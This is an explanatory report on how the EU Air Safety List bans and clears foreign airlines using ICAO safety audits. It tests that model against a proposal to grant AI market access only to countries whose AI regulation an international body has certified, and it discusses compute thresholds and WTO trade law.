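# The EU Air Safety List as a model for certification-based AI market access

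## The list and the international safety audits behind it

The EU Air Safety List names the airlines that may not fly to, from or over the European Union, or may do so only under restrictions, because they fall short of international safety standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has published it since 2006. Most of the airlines are listed because their country's aviation authority cannot meet its duty to supervise them, in which case the Commission can ban every airline that authority has certified. These country-wide bans interest people who write about governing artificial intelligence. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries for how well they regulate AI, and that other countries refuse products built on AI from places without a certificate. They cite aviation as a precedent but describe the American programme, so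 this report uses the European list as a second case to test the idea.

### Who certifies and who checks

Under the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation. Each state then writes those standards into its own law, licenses and inspects its own pilots and airlines, and grounds them if it must. This work is called safety oversight.

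An airliner may land in several countries in a week, and it would be impractical for each of them to examine the aircraft and crew from scratch. Article 33 of the convention avoids this by requiring member states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness or a crew licence from the state where the aircraft is registered, provided that the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. The article does not mention the air operator certificate, which permits a company to run an airline, but Annex 6 to the convention contains a similar rule for it.

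Recognition depends on the proviso, but Article 33 appoints nobody to judge whether a state has met it, and for about half a century no international body checked systematically. A state that doubted another's certificates had to form its own view. It could legally act on that view because recognising a pilot's licence does not grant a right to land. Under Article 1 each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and under Article 6 no scheduled international service may enter without that state's permission. Article 5 is less restrictive for charter flights, though the host state may still attach whatever conditions it thinks desirable to picking up and setting down passengers.

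### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in 1999, after accidents rose through the late 1980s and the 1990s. By the start of 2025 it had carried out USOAP activities in 187 of its 193 member states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO. The auditors examine each state's aviation authority rather than its airlines.

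Work starts well before anyone travels. ICAO chooses states each year by weighing their earlier results, the amount of flying they oversee and their progress on known problems. The state uploads information about its aviation system to an online platform, and ICAO uses this to settle the length of the visit and the size of the team. States also mark themselves. Training slides from 2024, the *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024), tell officials to go through the audit questions and label each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. (CMA stands for the "continuous monitoring approach" that ICAO adopted in 2013, under which it collects information between audits as well.)

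The questions are the core of the audit, and the edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 of them, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Each belongs to one of eight areas, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements" of an oversight system. Five of these elements concern what a state has set up: its aviation law, detailed regulations, a competent authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance for them. The other three concern how the state uses these in licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence that the state complies on a question, they mark it "not satisfactory" and issue a finding for that question alone.

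From the answers ICAO calculates a percentage that it calls effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A hypothetical state builds no aircraft, so 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to it, leaving 750. If auditors judge 600 of them satisfactory, the state scores 600 ÷ 750 × 100 = 80% and has 150 findings to resolve. If it later fixes 30 of these to ICAO's satisfaction, its score rises to 630 ÷ 750 × 100 = 84%.

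The score weights every question equally. A missing procedure for amending regulations lowers it as much as a failure to inspect airlines, so two states at 80% can have quite different problems. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating separate scores for the three elements that concern practice and for a set of priority questions with a large bearing on operational safety. *Effective Implementation*, the ICAO technical note that defines the score, acknowledges that the questions cover only a sample of ICAO's standards.

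The average score at the end of 2024 was 68.67%, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. South Africa scored much higher, with a preliminary 95.12% after a follow-up visit, according to African Pilot's *South Africa Ranks 8th Globally on Aviation Safety* (2026). States averaged 78.3% on having an aviation law, 63.1% on surveillance and only 57.1% on resolving the safety problems they had found, which suggests that passing a statute is easier than keeping inspectors on the job for years afterwards. ICAO compared successive audits over the decade and counted 50 cases in which a state's score rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15. ICAO reads this as evidence that its programme has a positive effect. The average did rise, but the declines show that a good rating can become outdated.

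After the audit, the state files a corrective action plan setting out how it will deal with each finding. ICAO closes a finding only after the state has resolved every deficiency described in it and ICAO has verified the evidence. Headquarters staff can check paperwork problems, such as a missing regulation, from documents. If the problem concerns practice, ICAO sends a team on a "coordinated validation mission". Progress is slow. In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to the programme's newsletter, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), and states postponed seven activities in a year when only 20 took place. A study group set up in 2026 is considering, among other things, whether to revise the policies and timelines for corrective action plans.

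ICAO has a separate warning for the worst cases, the Significant Safety Concern. It raises one when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it even though the holder does not meet the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. A specific failure triggers the concern, rather than a particular score. A state that ignores a mandatory request for information can also receive one if the circumstances warrant it. A concern need not involve airlines. For example, ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported a Zimbabwean concern about air navigation services as resolved in August 2026.

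ICAO publishes each state's scores by area in *USOAP Results*, an online viewer open to anyone, and also names the states with an open Significant Safety Concern. ICAO shares the technical details behind each concern with the state itself and all other member states, "to facilitate any actions that they may consider necessary". It does not ban anyone or tell its members to do so. Nor does it advise passengers whether to board. It refers people who ask whether an airline is safe to the travel advisories of national or regional authorities.

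### How markets supply the sanction

A poor audit result therefore has consequences only if another government acts on it. The governments with the most leverage are those whose airports foreign airlines badly want to serve. The United States and the EU both use this leverage, but in different ways.

The American instrument, the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA), has rated countries since 1992. The Federal Aviation Administration examines whether a foreign aviation authority oversees its airlines to ICAO's standards. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or sell seats there through a partner airline. It puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States, but those already flying there may generally continue at their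 existing level under closer inspection.

One of the EU's two instruments is a permit for individual airlines. A non-EU airline needs a Third Country Operator (TCO) authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it flies commercially to the EU. The burden is on the airline to satisfy EASA, which can reject the application on safety grounds. EASA also monitors the airlines it approves and can suspend or revoke their authorisations. The authorisation covers only safety, and traffic rights are handled separately.

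The other instrument, the Air Safety List, is based on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), which takes its standards from the Chicago Convention and its annexes, and from EU law where that applies. The Commission decides which airlines go on the list, assisted by a committee of member state experts, and each member state must enforce the bans in its own territory. Decisions under each European instrument can affect decisions under the other. According to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and bans Fly Baghdad* (2023), EASA refused the Iraqi airline Fly Baghdad a TCO authorisation on safety grounds in 2023, and the Commission then put the airline on the list.

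Every foreign airline needs a permit, but the permit system deals only with airlines that apply. The list can include airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn Europeans who might board one elsewhere, and it can ban all the airlines of a country at once. It also reaches passengers through ticket sellers, who must tell customers which airline will operate the flight and offer a refund or another route if a ban leads to its cancellation. In a survey that the Commission published with the latest update, only 12% of Europeans said they check the list before flying, but only 8% said they would book with an airline they knew to be on it (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). The booking figure reflects stated intentions, and a cheap fare might change some of them.

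Under the regulation, the Commission must take particular account of ICAO's USOAP audits and the related corrective action plans when it judges whether a foreign authority can enforce the standards. The regulation sets no pass mark, and the Commission must decide each case on its merits, so a low audit score does not by itself put a country on the list.

A banned airline may still sell flights to the EU if it hires aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned and meets the standards. The European Commission warns that such an aircraft may carry the banned airline's livery.

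### Origin and current totals

Before 2006, each European country kept its own list of banned airlines, and an airline banned in one could still fly to its neighbour. The danger of this became clear on 3 January 2004, when a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh. All 148 people on board died, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 over safety problems, but France had not, and the passengers had no easy way to learn of the Swiss ban.

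The regulation followed on 14 December 2005. Member states had until 16 February 2006 to report their national bans to the Commission, with reasons. The Commission then had one month from receiving the reports to draw up a common list, and the first list appeared in March 2006. A member state may still impose an immediate ban in an emergency, or keep a ban over a safety problem that specifically affects it, but it must inform the Commission, which then informs the other member states.

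The Commission published the 48th update on 8 June 2026, and no later one had appeared by early December. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports that 154 airlines are banned. Of these, 126 hold certificates from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considers inadequate, 22 are Russian, and six, including Air Zimbabwe and Iraqi Airways, are listed for their own safety deficiencies. Two more airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with specific types of aircraft.

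*These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe* (Suleiman, 2026) names 16 countries, 12 of them in Africa: Angola, Tanzania, Sudan, Libya, Eritrea, Djibouti, Liberia, Sierra Leone, Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, and the two Congos. The other four are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname. Only Angola has exceptions, for two of its airlines. The figure of 126 is best read as a minimum, because when the Commission bans all of a country's airlines, it may not know every one by name, and the ban covers the unnamed ones too.

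## How an airline or a whole country is banned and cleared

A case usually starts with information from outside the Commission. Under the 2005 regulation, every member state and EASA must send the Commission any information that may be relevant to the list, and a member state can request a change. The Commission can also act on its own initiative, and it must check at least every three months whether the list needs updating.

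### From a warning to a ban

EASA supplies much of the evidence. Before the June 2026 update, it briefed the Commission on its TCO assessments and on ramp inspections, which are spot checks by European inspectors of foreign aircraft parked at EU airports. Other governments and international organisations also contributed, according to the recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU regulation) reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026).

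Article 7 requires the Commission to give the airline a chance to be heard, with some allowance for urgent cases. In practice the Commission tells the airline which facts it intends to rely on, lets it read the documents, takes written comments and invites it to speak to the EU Air Safety Committee. The article mentions only the airline, but the Commission also hears the national aviation authority, whose work is often the real subject of the case.

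The member state experts on the committee, which the Commission chairs, then vote on the draft decision. The vote follows the EU's "examination procedure", in which a qualified majority of member states can block a draft, subject to appeal. In May 2026 the experts were unanimous, according to the European Commission. The Commission adopts the decision as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The regulation of 8 June 2026 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 10 June and took effect the next day.

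Two faster routes exist for emergencies. Under Article 6, a member state that imposes an emergency national ban must ask without delay for a change to the common EU list. Under Article 5, the Commission can impose a provisional ban if national measures have not dealt with an evident and serious risk. It must first consult the committee, whose advice is not binding. Within 10 working days, it must put the matter to the committee again, this time under the full procedure, and confirm, amend, revoke or extend the ban.

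### What the Commission weighs

Part A of the regulation's annex sets out the criteria for a ban, which the Commission last amended in 2023. The criteria fall into three groups.

The first criterion for a ban is verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline. This evidence can come from ramp inspections, accidents that indicate an underlying problem, another country's ban or EASA's TCO process. The second is the airline's inability or unwillingness to correct them, for instance if it answers enquiries late or evasively, or submits an inadequate plan to correct a serious deficiency.

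The third group concerns the airline's national authority. The Commission considers whether the authority cooperates when others raise concerns, whether it can enforce international standards, and whether the state where the aircraft are registered can oversee them. It also considers ICAO's audits, whether another state has refused or revoked permission for any airline under the same authority, and whether an airline obtained its certificate somewhere other than its principal place of business.

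The annex lets the Commission choose between banning one airline and banning every airline certified in the same state. It sets no pass mark for audit scores, and a Significant Safety Concern does not automatically trigger a ban.

Suriname shows that a country-wide ban can come many years after an adverse audit. In 2009 ICAO found that Surinamese inspectors lacked the legal power to enter airlines' premises and see their documents. In July 2010 the European Commission banned only one Surinamese airline, Blue Wing Airlines. A second ICAO audit in 2012 also found deficiencies. EU experts did not inspect Suriname's aviation authority until February 2025, when they found that the 2009 problems remained and the country's aviation act had not been amended since 2002. The Commission banned all Surinamese airlines that June and gave its reasons in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144*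 (2025). ICAO's findings strengthened the case for the ban, but most of the evidence came from the EU's own inspection.

### One airline or all of them

Air Express Algeria is a private airline that mainly serves the oil and gas industry from Hassi Messaoud, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*. It applied for a TCO authorisation on 2 June 2025. EASA found no verifiable evidence that the airline ran a training programme for its flight crews and refused the application on 19 December. On 4 March 2026 the Commission told the airline and the Algerian authority that the case would go to the committee in May.

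At the hearing on 19 May, the authority said that the airline had fixed everything except one missing department, due in September 2026. The airline then told the committee that its corrections would not be complete until the end of the year. The airline could not adequately explain the missing training programme and records, and it emerged that some of its medical evacuation flights to the EU had wrongly operated under private flying rules when they needed a TCO authorisation. In the Polish text of the June 2026 regulation, the European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Commission concluded that the contradiction between the two accounts had damaged the authority's credibility as a supervisor.

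Yet the Commission banned only the airline, which suggests that a poor ICAO audit does not automatically lead to a country-wide ban. ICAO had audited Algeria in February 2025 and found serious shortcomings in licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. By the hearing, Algeria's aviation authority had carried out just 12% of its corrective plans for flight operations, licensing and airworthiness. The Commission told member states to prioritise ramp inspections of Algerian aircraft and kept open the option of further action.

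Listing one airline can be the first step towards a country-wide ban. EASA refused Air Tanzania a TCO authorisation, and the Commission put the airline on the list in December 2024 (AviTrader, *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU*). EU experts visited the Tanzanian authority from 9 to 13 December. They found that it had too few qualified inspectors and had issued certificates of airworthiness without enough assurance that the aircraft met the criteria. They also inspected two other Tanzanian airlines and found deficiencies at both, including faults at Coastal Air that the authority should have caught when it certified or supervised the airline.

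The Tanzanian authority submitted several versions of a corrective action plan, but at the hearing on 13 May 2025 the committee did not believe its account of progress. The authority had, for example, marked its staff shortage as resolved because it planned to recruit, although new inspectors would still need training. No Tanzanian airline attended the hearing. On 3 June the European Commission extended the ban to every airline certified in the country, about six months after listing the first.

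EU experts inspected the aviation authorities of Tanzania and Suriname before the country-wide bans on both. The recitals on Algeria describe no such visit. That probably explains much of the difference in how the countries were treated, though the Commission does not give it as a reason.

### What a country must show to be cleared

To remove an airline, the Commission must find that the original deficiencies have gone and that no other reason for a ban remains. Part B of the annex lists seven kinds of evidence that it may consider:

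- verifiable evidence of lasting corrections, showing that the airline fully complies with the standards
- documented recertification of the airlines under ICAO's process
- verifiable evidence that the authority complies with the standards and applies them
- its capability to enforce a sound regulatory system
- effective surveillance of its airlines
- information from EASA's TCO process
- the results of ramp inspections

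The word "verifiable" mattered when Armenia's authority asked in November 2025 for its airlines to be removed from the list. The Commission had banned all of them in June 2020. The authority reported that it had closed 31 of the 58 observations from an EU visit in September 2025, but the Commission and the committee could not confirm those closures because they depended on the authority's own interpretation. The visiting experts had also found checklists completed without anyone checking key requirements in practice, and a helicopter operator certified with a checklist meant for aeroplanes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) kept the ban, partly because Armenia had not adequately analysed why the faults arose and so could not show that they would stay fixed.

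An airline can leave the list before its country does. The Commission banned TAAG Angola Airlines in July 2007 and every other Angolan airline in November 2008. It eased TAAG's ban to restrictions in July 2009 and lifted those in April 2019, while the country-wide ban remained. In an April 2026 audit, EASA closed one significant finding but made 12 new ones, and it kept TAAG under intensified surveillance.

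### Kyrgyzstan, 2006 to 2026

Kyrgyzstan was banned and then cleared nearly 20 years later. European experts visited from 10 to 15 September 2006, and on 12 October the European Commission banned every airline certified there. Its reasons, given in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1543/2006* (2006), were that the authority could not adequately enforce international standards and that most of the airlines the experts visited did not have their principal place of business in the country. An authority will struggle to supervise an airline run from another country. Kyrgyzstan had by then withdrawn the certificates of two airlines, Phoenix Aviation and Star Jet, but the Commission still banned the rest.

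A decade later, ICAO's 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan led to two Significant Safety Concerns, one about the licensing of personnel and the other about aircraft operations, according to *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns*, an article in ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation. International help followed, including 11 missions organised by ICAO. On one, from 23 to 25 January 2018, ICAO experts worked with Kyrgyz inspectors on a national safety plan and shared expertise on licensing crews and certifying airlines (ICAO, 2018). Kyrgyzstan resolved both concerns, and its effective implementation score rose from 65.28% to 72.41%, according to ICAO. The new score is above the average for all states at the end of 2024, but the EU ban stayed in place.

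Kyrgyzstan and the Commission renewed contact in 2023, and EASA began a technical assistance project that included a practice EU inspection. The Kyrgyz aviation authority's structure seemed adequate for its size, but it needed to work more effectively, and national law still did not fully cover five annexes to the Chicago Convention. In June 2025 the Commission found too little evidence to lift the ban. The authority had meanwhile hired Catalin Radu, a former head of Kazakhstan's aviation administration, as a consultant, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies*.

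At a technical meeting on 7 and 8 October 2025, the Kyrgyz aviation authority reported that it had doubled its staff in flight operations, licensing and airworthiness. Parliament had passed a new Air Code, but it was not yet in force. The Commission praised the reforms but refused to send inspectors until the code was in force and the authority had recertified every airline under it. In November the Kyrgyz government brought the start of recertification forward to 1 December. The EU updated the list on 8 December, keeping the ban and naming 16 Kyrgyz airlines.

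Kyrgyzstan's authority told the committee that recertification, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, cut the number of active certificates from 21 to eight. ch-aviation reports that the authority had recently suspended five airlines' certificates, leaving seven active. The two counts may refer to different dates. On either count, Kyrgyzstan got off the list partly by shrinking its industry to a size its inspectors could supervise, which the Commission had made a condition of the visit.

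EU experts inspected the authority and two airlines, AeroStan and Avia Traffic, from 23 to 27 March 2026. They judged the new legal framework acceptable and the airlines' systems satisfactory overall. They also made 23 observations and 12 recommendations, and found weaknesses in how the authority supervised non-destructive testing, in which technicians look for hidden flaws in aircraft parts without damaging them. At the hearing on 20 May, the authority reported that it had closed 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. The Commission lifted the ban on 8 June with some of this work unfinished, so it evidently required a working system of supervision but did not require every problem to be fixed first.

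Even after Kyrgyzstan's removal from the list, each Kyrgyz airline needs EU operating approval and suitable aircraft before it can fly to the EU. The state-owned Asman Airlines is waiting for two Airbus A321s, due in March 2027, before it can start a planned service to Germany, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). The committee wants a report on Kyrgyzstan before each of its meetings, and member states must continue to prioritize ramp inspections of Kyrgyz aircraft.

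The EU ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines outlasted ICAO's concerns by years because ICAO and the Commission were judging different things. ICAO could withdraw its concerns once Kyrgyzstan had dealt with the specific failures behind them. The Commission had to be satisfied that the country's aviation authority could supervise all its airlines and keep doing so, and it first wanted to see new law applied in practice. ICAO's positive findings counted for little in the Commission's published reasoning. Adylbek Kasymaliev, who chairs Kyrgyzstan's Cabinet of Ministers, cited a compliance rate of 85.76% in international audits when he met the committee's chair during the EU visit, according to 24.kg's *EU may lift aviation restrictions on Kyrgyzstan in May*. But the Commission's recitals on Kyrgyzstan from 2025 and 2026 mention neither ICAO's audit score nor the resolved concerns.

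Some of the delay may simply have come from a lapse in talks. The Commission refers to "renewed contacts" since 2023, which suggests that talks had lapsed before then, and the process took about three years once they resumed. A ban has no expiry date, so a country that does not press its case can stay on the list for a long time.

The June 2026 list still bans all of Nepal's airlines and names 20 of them. The Commission briefed the committee on Nepal's safety situation before both the June 2025 and June 2026 updates, but neither regulation contains an assessment of the country. The Commission gives detailed reasons when it changes the list or is actively consulting with a country, but it may give none when a country simply remains banned. This makes it hard to tell where the EU's current judgment differs from ICAO's.

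### Russia and the question of politics

The Commission banned the 22 Russian airlines individually, citing serious safety deficiencies, rather than imposing a country-wide ban. It added most of them to the list in April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Commission said it acted because Russia's aviation authority had let airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness. Adina Vălean, then the EU's transport commissioner, denied that the ban was another sanction.

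The safety ground for listing Russian airlines is real, because recognition under the Chicago Convention depends on a valid airworthiness certificate, and the EU's criteria cover a state that cannot properly oversee the aircraft on its register. But the problem arose from the conflict. EU sanctions had obliged European leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, and Russia kept many of the aircraft and moved them to its own register. The listing made little immediate difference to flights, because the EU had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in February 2022. It would matter more if the sanctions ended, because the safety ban would remain until the Commission was satisfied that the deficiencies had been corrected.

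So the ban has a legal basis in safety, even though a political conflict created the conditions for it. The published record doesn't show whether the Commission would have acted as quickly against a friendly country, and its December 2025 regulation names the 22 airlines without a recital explaining why they are still listed. According to the European Commission, 75% of Europeans in the survey released with the June 2026 update trusted the EU to update the list on safety criteria and without political or economic influence. The survey measures the list's reputation, which would suffer if governments came to see its safety findings as a cover for foreign policy.

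## The proposal to admit AI only from certified countries

The EU gathers the evidence against a foreign airline, judges it and imposes the ban, so a government that distrusts the EU may also distrust its verdict. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes splitting up these jobs for AI. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge whether each country regulates AI properly, and other governments would ban products built on AI from countries that failed. Most of the paper's 12 authors are academics, and two are from Microsoft. The paper focuses on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety, and excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence use.

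### From agreed standards to a trade ban

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for regulating AI, and each country could choose how to meet them in its own law. Even agreeing on the standards could be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions, concentrated in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where older laws already forbade the underlying conduct. Only a handful of the jurisdictions prohibit AI based on its capabilities, which is closer to what a standard for frontier models would need.

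The IAIO would then audit each country to see whether it had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The proposal's example for assessing enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their statutes.

A country that passed would receive a certificate. Certified countries would allow the import or sale of relevant AI products only if every country in the supply chain was also certified. They could also withhold chips, models and other inputs from uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee a supply of chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

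To show what the standards might require, the authors sketch licensing rules that each country would have to adopt:

- **Models** trained with more than, for example, 10^24 computing operations. The developer would tell the regulator about the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside party would assess the risks.
- **Companies** that train models above a certain size. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed earlier rules.
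- **Data centres** with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips. They would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report frontier training.

The two numerical thresholds roughly match each other. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 1,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, the time needed to reach the model threshold would be:

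10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The figures were already low in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the model threshold. It also puts the thresholds that governments had adopted by 2024 at around 10^26, although the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. The same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26. Today's leading models are several generations newer than GPT-4, so a rule set at 10^24 would probably cover many models that are far behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the number, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing.

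### Why certify countries

Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect companies, and the International AI Organization (IAIO) would check the regulators. The main reason for this division is secrecy. An inspector may need to see a frontier model's internal workings and training methods to judge whether it is safe. If an international body did the inspecting, its staff could pass those secrets to rival states, and hackers would have another place to steal them from.

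Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove the problem, because the people who write the standards may also need to know the secrets. A sensible computing threshold depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, and a laboratory that had just made its training ten times more efficient would not want to tell a foreign official. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets member states share intelligence with a few trusted staff. A state could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, though other states might then find it less persuasive.

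Many countries could not afford a capable AI regulator. At a country's request, the IAIO would monitor that country's companies directly, while the country kept the power to punish them. The IAIO could also help countries build their own regulators. The proposal cites the precedent of Kyrgyzstan, for which ICAO organised help, including experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, after a 2016 audit.

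The scheme would not need every country at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the IAIO and use their trade policies to draw others in. Harack (2024) writes in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that no treaty would be necessary. The full paper recommends that governments settle the structure within six months of a global summit, and notes that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. But the IAIO's central task would be auditing countries, and ICAO did not begin doing that everywhere until 55 years after the convention.

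### Making enforcement the default

International agreements are often weakly enforced because punishing a country also hurts the punisher. A government that blocks a partner's goods loses trade, so each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. If it later let in uncertified products, it would risk losing the certificate and its access to the other markets. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to act together, would then happen unless they acted together to stop it.

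Harack calls the import ban "strong" enforcement. Under the "basic" version, each country decides for itself whether to restrict trade. The full paper presents the ban as an option that could follow after some lead time, while the shorter summary includes it in the standards from the outset. According to the proposal, a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation.

The strong version is vulnerable to the departure of a large market. Suppose that ten countries hold certificates and the largest, which supplies most of the models the others use, withdraws. The other nine must ban products built on its AI. One of them decides that the ban would do it more harm than losing its own certificate, so it leaves too, which shrinks the market shared by the remaining eight. Trager and colleagues accept that such a cascade could reduce the agreement to its basic version or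 end it. The EU Air Safety List does not depend on other countries in this way. The EU could keep banning airlines even if the United States stopped rating aviation authorities.

### What the paper takes from aviation

The proposal takes its basic structure from aviation, where ICAO audits states and publishes the results, and national governments attach consequences to them. Its main example is the American IASA programme, which it describes as allowing the Federal Aviation Administration to prohibit a country's airlines from operating in the United States. That description fits the European list better than IASA, which generally allows existing flights to continue.

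The paper mentions the EU only to say that it and China "have adopted related policies". A footnote cites Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's general law on aviation safety. The paper never names the EU Air Safety List or Regulation 2111/2005, so the comparison below does not come from the paper.

| | EU Air Safety List | Proposed AI regime |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An airline is not banned unless listed, but needs a TCO authorisation to fly commercially to the EU | A product is excluded unless every country in its AI supply chain has a certificate |
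| Who judges | The Commission, with member state experts | The IAIO |
| How | Case by case, with ICAO's audits as one source of evidence | By a certificate that decides whether the product may enter |
| Who can be excluded | One airline or all of a country's airlines | Whole countries |
| What is refused | A flight by a banned airline | A product with uncertified AI anywhere in its supply chain |
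| Exceptions | The Commission can clear one airline while its country stays banned | The paper describes none for a safe company in an uncertified country |

If the IAIO's certificate alone decided market access, a country would avoid the kind of second examination that kept Kyrgyzstan's airlines banned after ICAO was satisfied, but much more would depend on the IAIO getting its audits right. The proposal does allow some further checking, since states could run their own certification programmes alongside the IAIO's, as the United States does in aviation.

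The supply-chain test is the largest departure from the European list. For example, a company in Country A might make software that schedules hospital appointments and want to sell it in Country B. Both countries are certified, but the software runs on a model licensed from a developer in Country C, which is not. Country B must refuse the software, even though Country A's regulator is competent. Under strong enforcement, Country A should already have blocked the model from entering. Under basic enforcement, Country A may have no rule requiring this, in which case Country B's check is the first.

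The company can switch to a model from a certified country. However safe its model is, the developer in Country C can enter the market only if it moves its training abroad or its government earns a certificate. The EU's aviation rules are less strict, since a banned airline can still sell flights to Europe that an approved airline operates.

It is unclear how much trade the test would affect. The proposal refers in one place to "relevant AI products", which could mean a short list, but elsewhere it calls for import rules to cover any AI involved in developing a product. Read literally, the broader wording would cover a chair if its designer had asked an uncertified chatbot for advice.

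### Whether trade law would allow it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than another's without a recognised justification. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the import and export restrictions they propose would be lawful. They acknowledge a debate over whether trade law covers AI, and assume that it does.

Governments may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protectionism. To decide what is necessary, WTO panels weigh how important the protected interest is, how much the measure helps, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The authors think the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI, partly because they would follow international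 standards. The authors also rely on exceptions for action a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

The security argument looks weaker than the proposal suggests. The clause it cites from the main agreement on trade in goods applies in time of war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels can review whether such an emergency exists. A permanent rule meant to prevent future accidents would be hard to justify under that clause.

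The safety argument is stronger, but an excluded country could point to less restrictive alternatives. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that an American regulator approve each frontier model in stages, from the initial idea to the period after release. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited third parties certify AI systems, using networks through which countries recognise each other's certificates. Either approach could admit a safe model from a badly regulated country. Supporters of the IAIO could reply that tests on a finished model do not show whether its developer can protect it from theft, and that foreign inspections would expose the secrets the IAIO's design is meant to protect.

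The WTO has already ruled on a similar ban, under which the United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified for protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the law unfairly, partly because it turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. In 2001 the same body accepted a revised scheme that recognised comparably effective foreign programmes. The IAIO's flexible standards would therefore make its ban easier to defend, but the ban would still be open to challenge because it gives a safe company in an uncertified country no route to market.

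Starting with a small group could create another difficulty under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. The agreement favours rules based on international standards, but it defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members, so a closed group would not qualify.

The EU Air Safety List offers little reassurance that the AI proposal would be legal, because the WTO's services agreement excludes air traffic rights. The EU can therefore ban an airline without having to show the WTO that a milder measure would not work.

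### Forerunners and later versions

About a month before the paper appeared, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) had already raised the possibility that future rules would limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance. It also pointed to ICAO and FATF as bodies that monitor how countries regulate.

The closest later proposal comes from Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who suggests an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips until they complied. The agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect some itself, so the plan would protect less secrecy than the IAIO's design does.

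Withholding chips has practical advantages as a sanction. A few companies in a handful of allied places make them, so a small group could enforce the agreement. Each generation becomes outdated so quickly that buyers cannot rely on a stockpile. Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can stop, unlike software. Belfield expects objections from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and thinks an agency without China is more likely than one that includes it.

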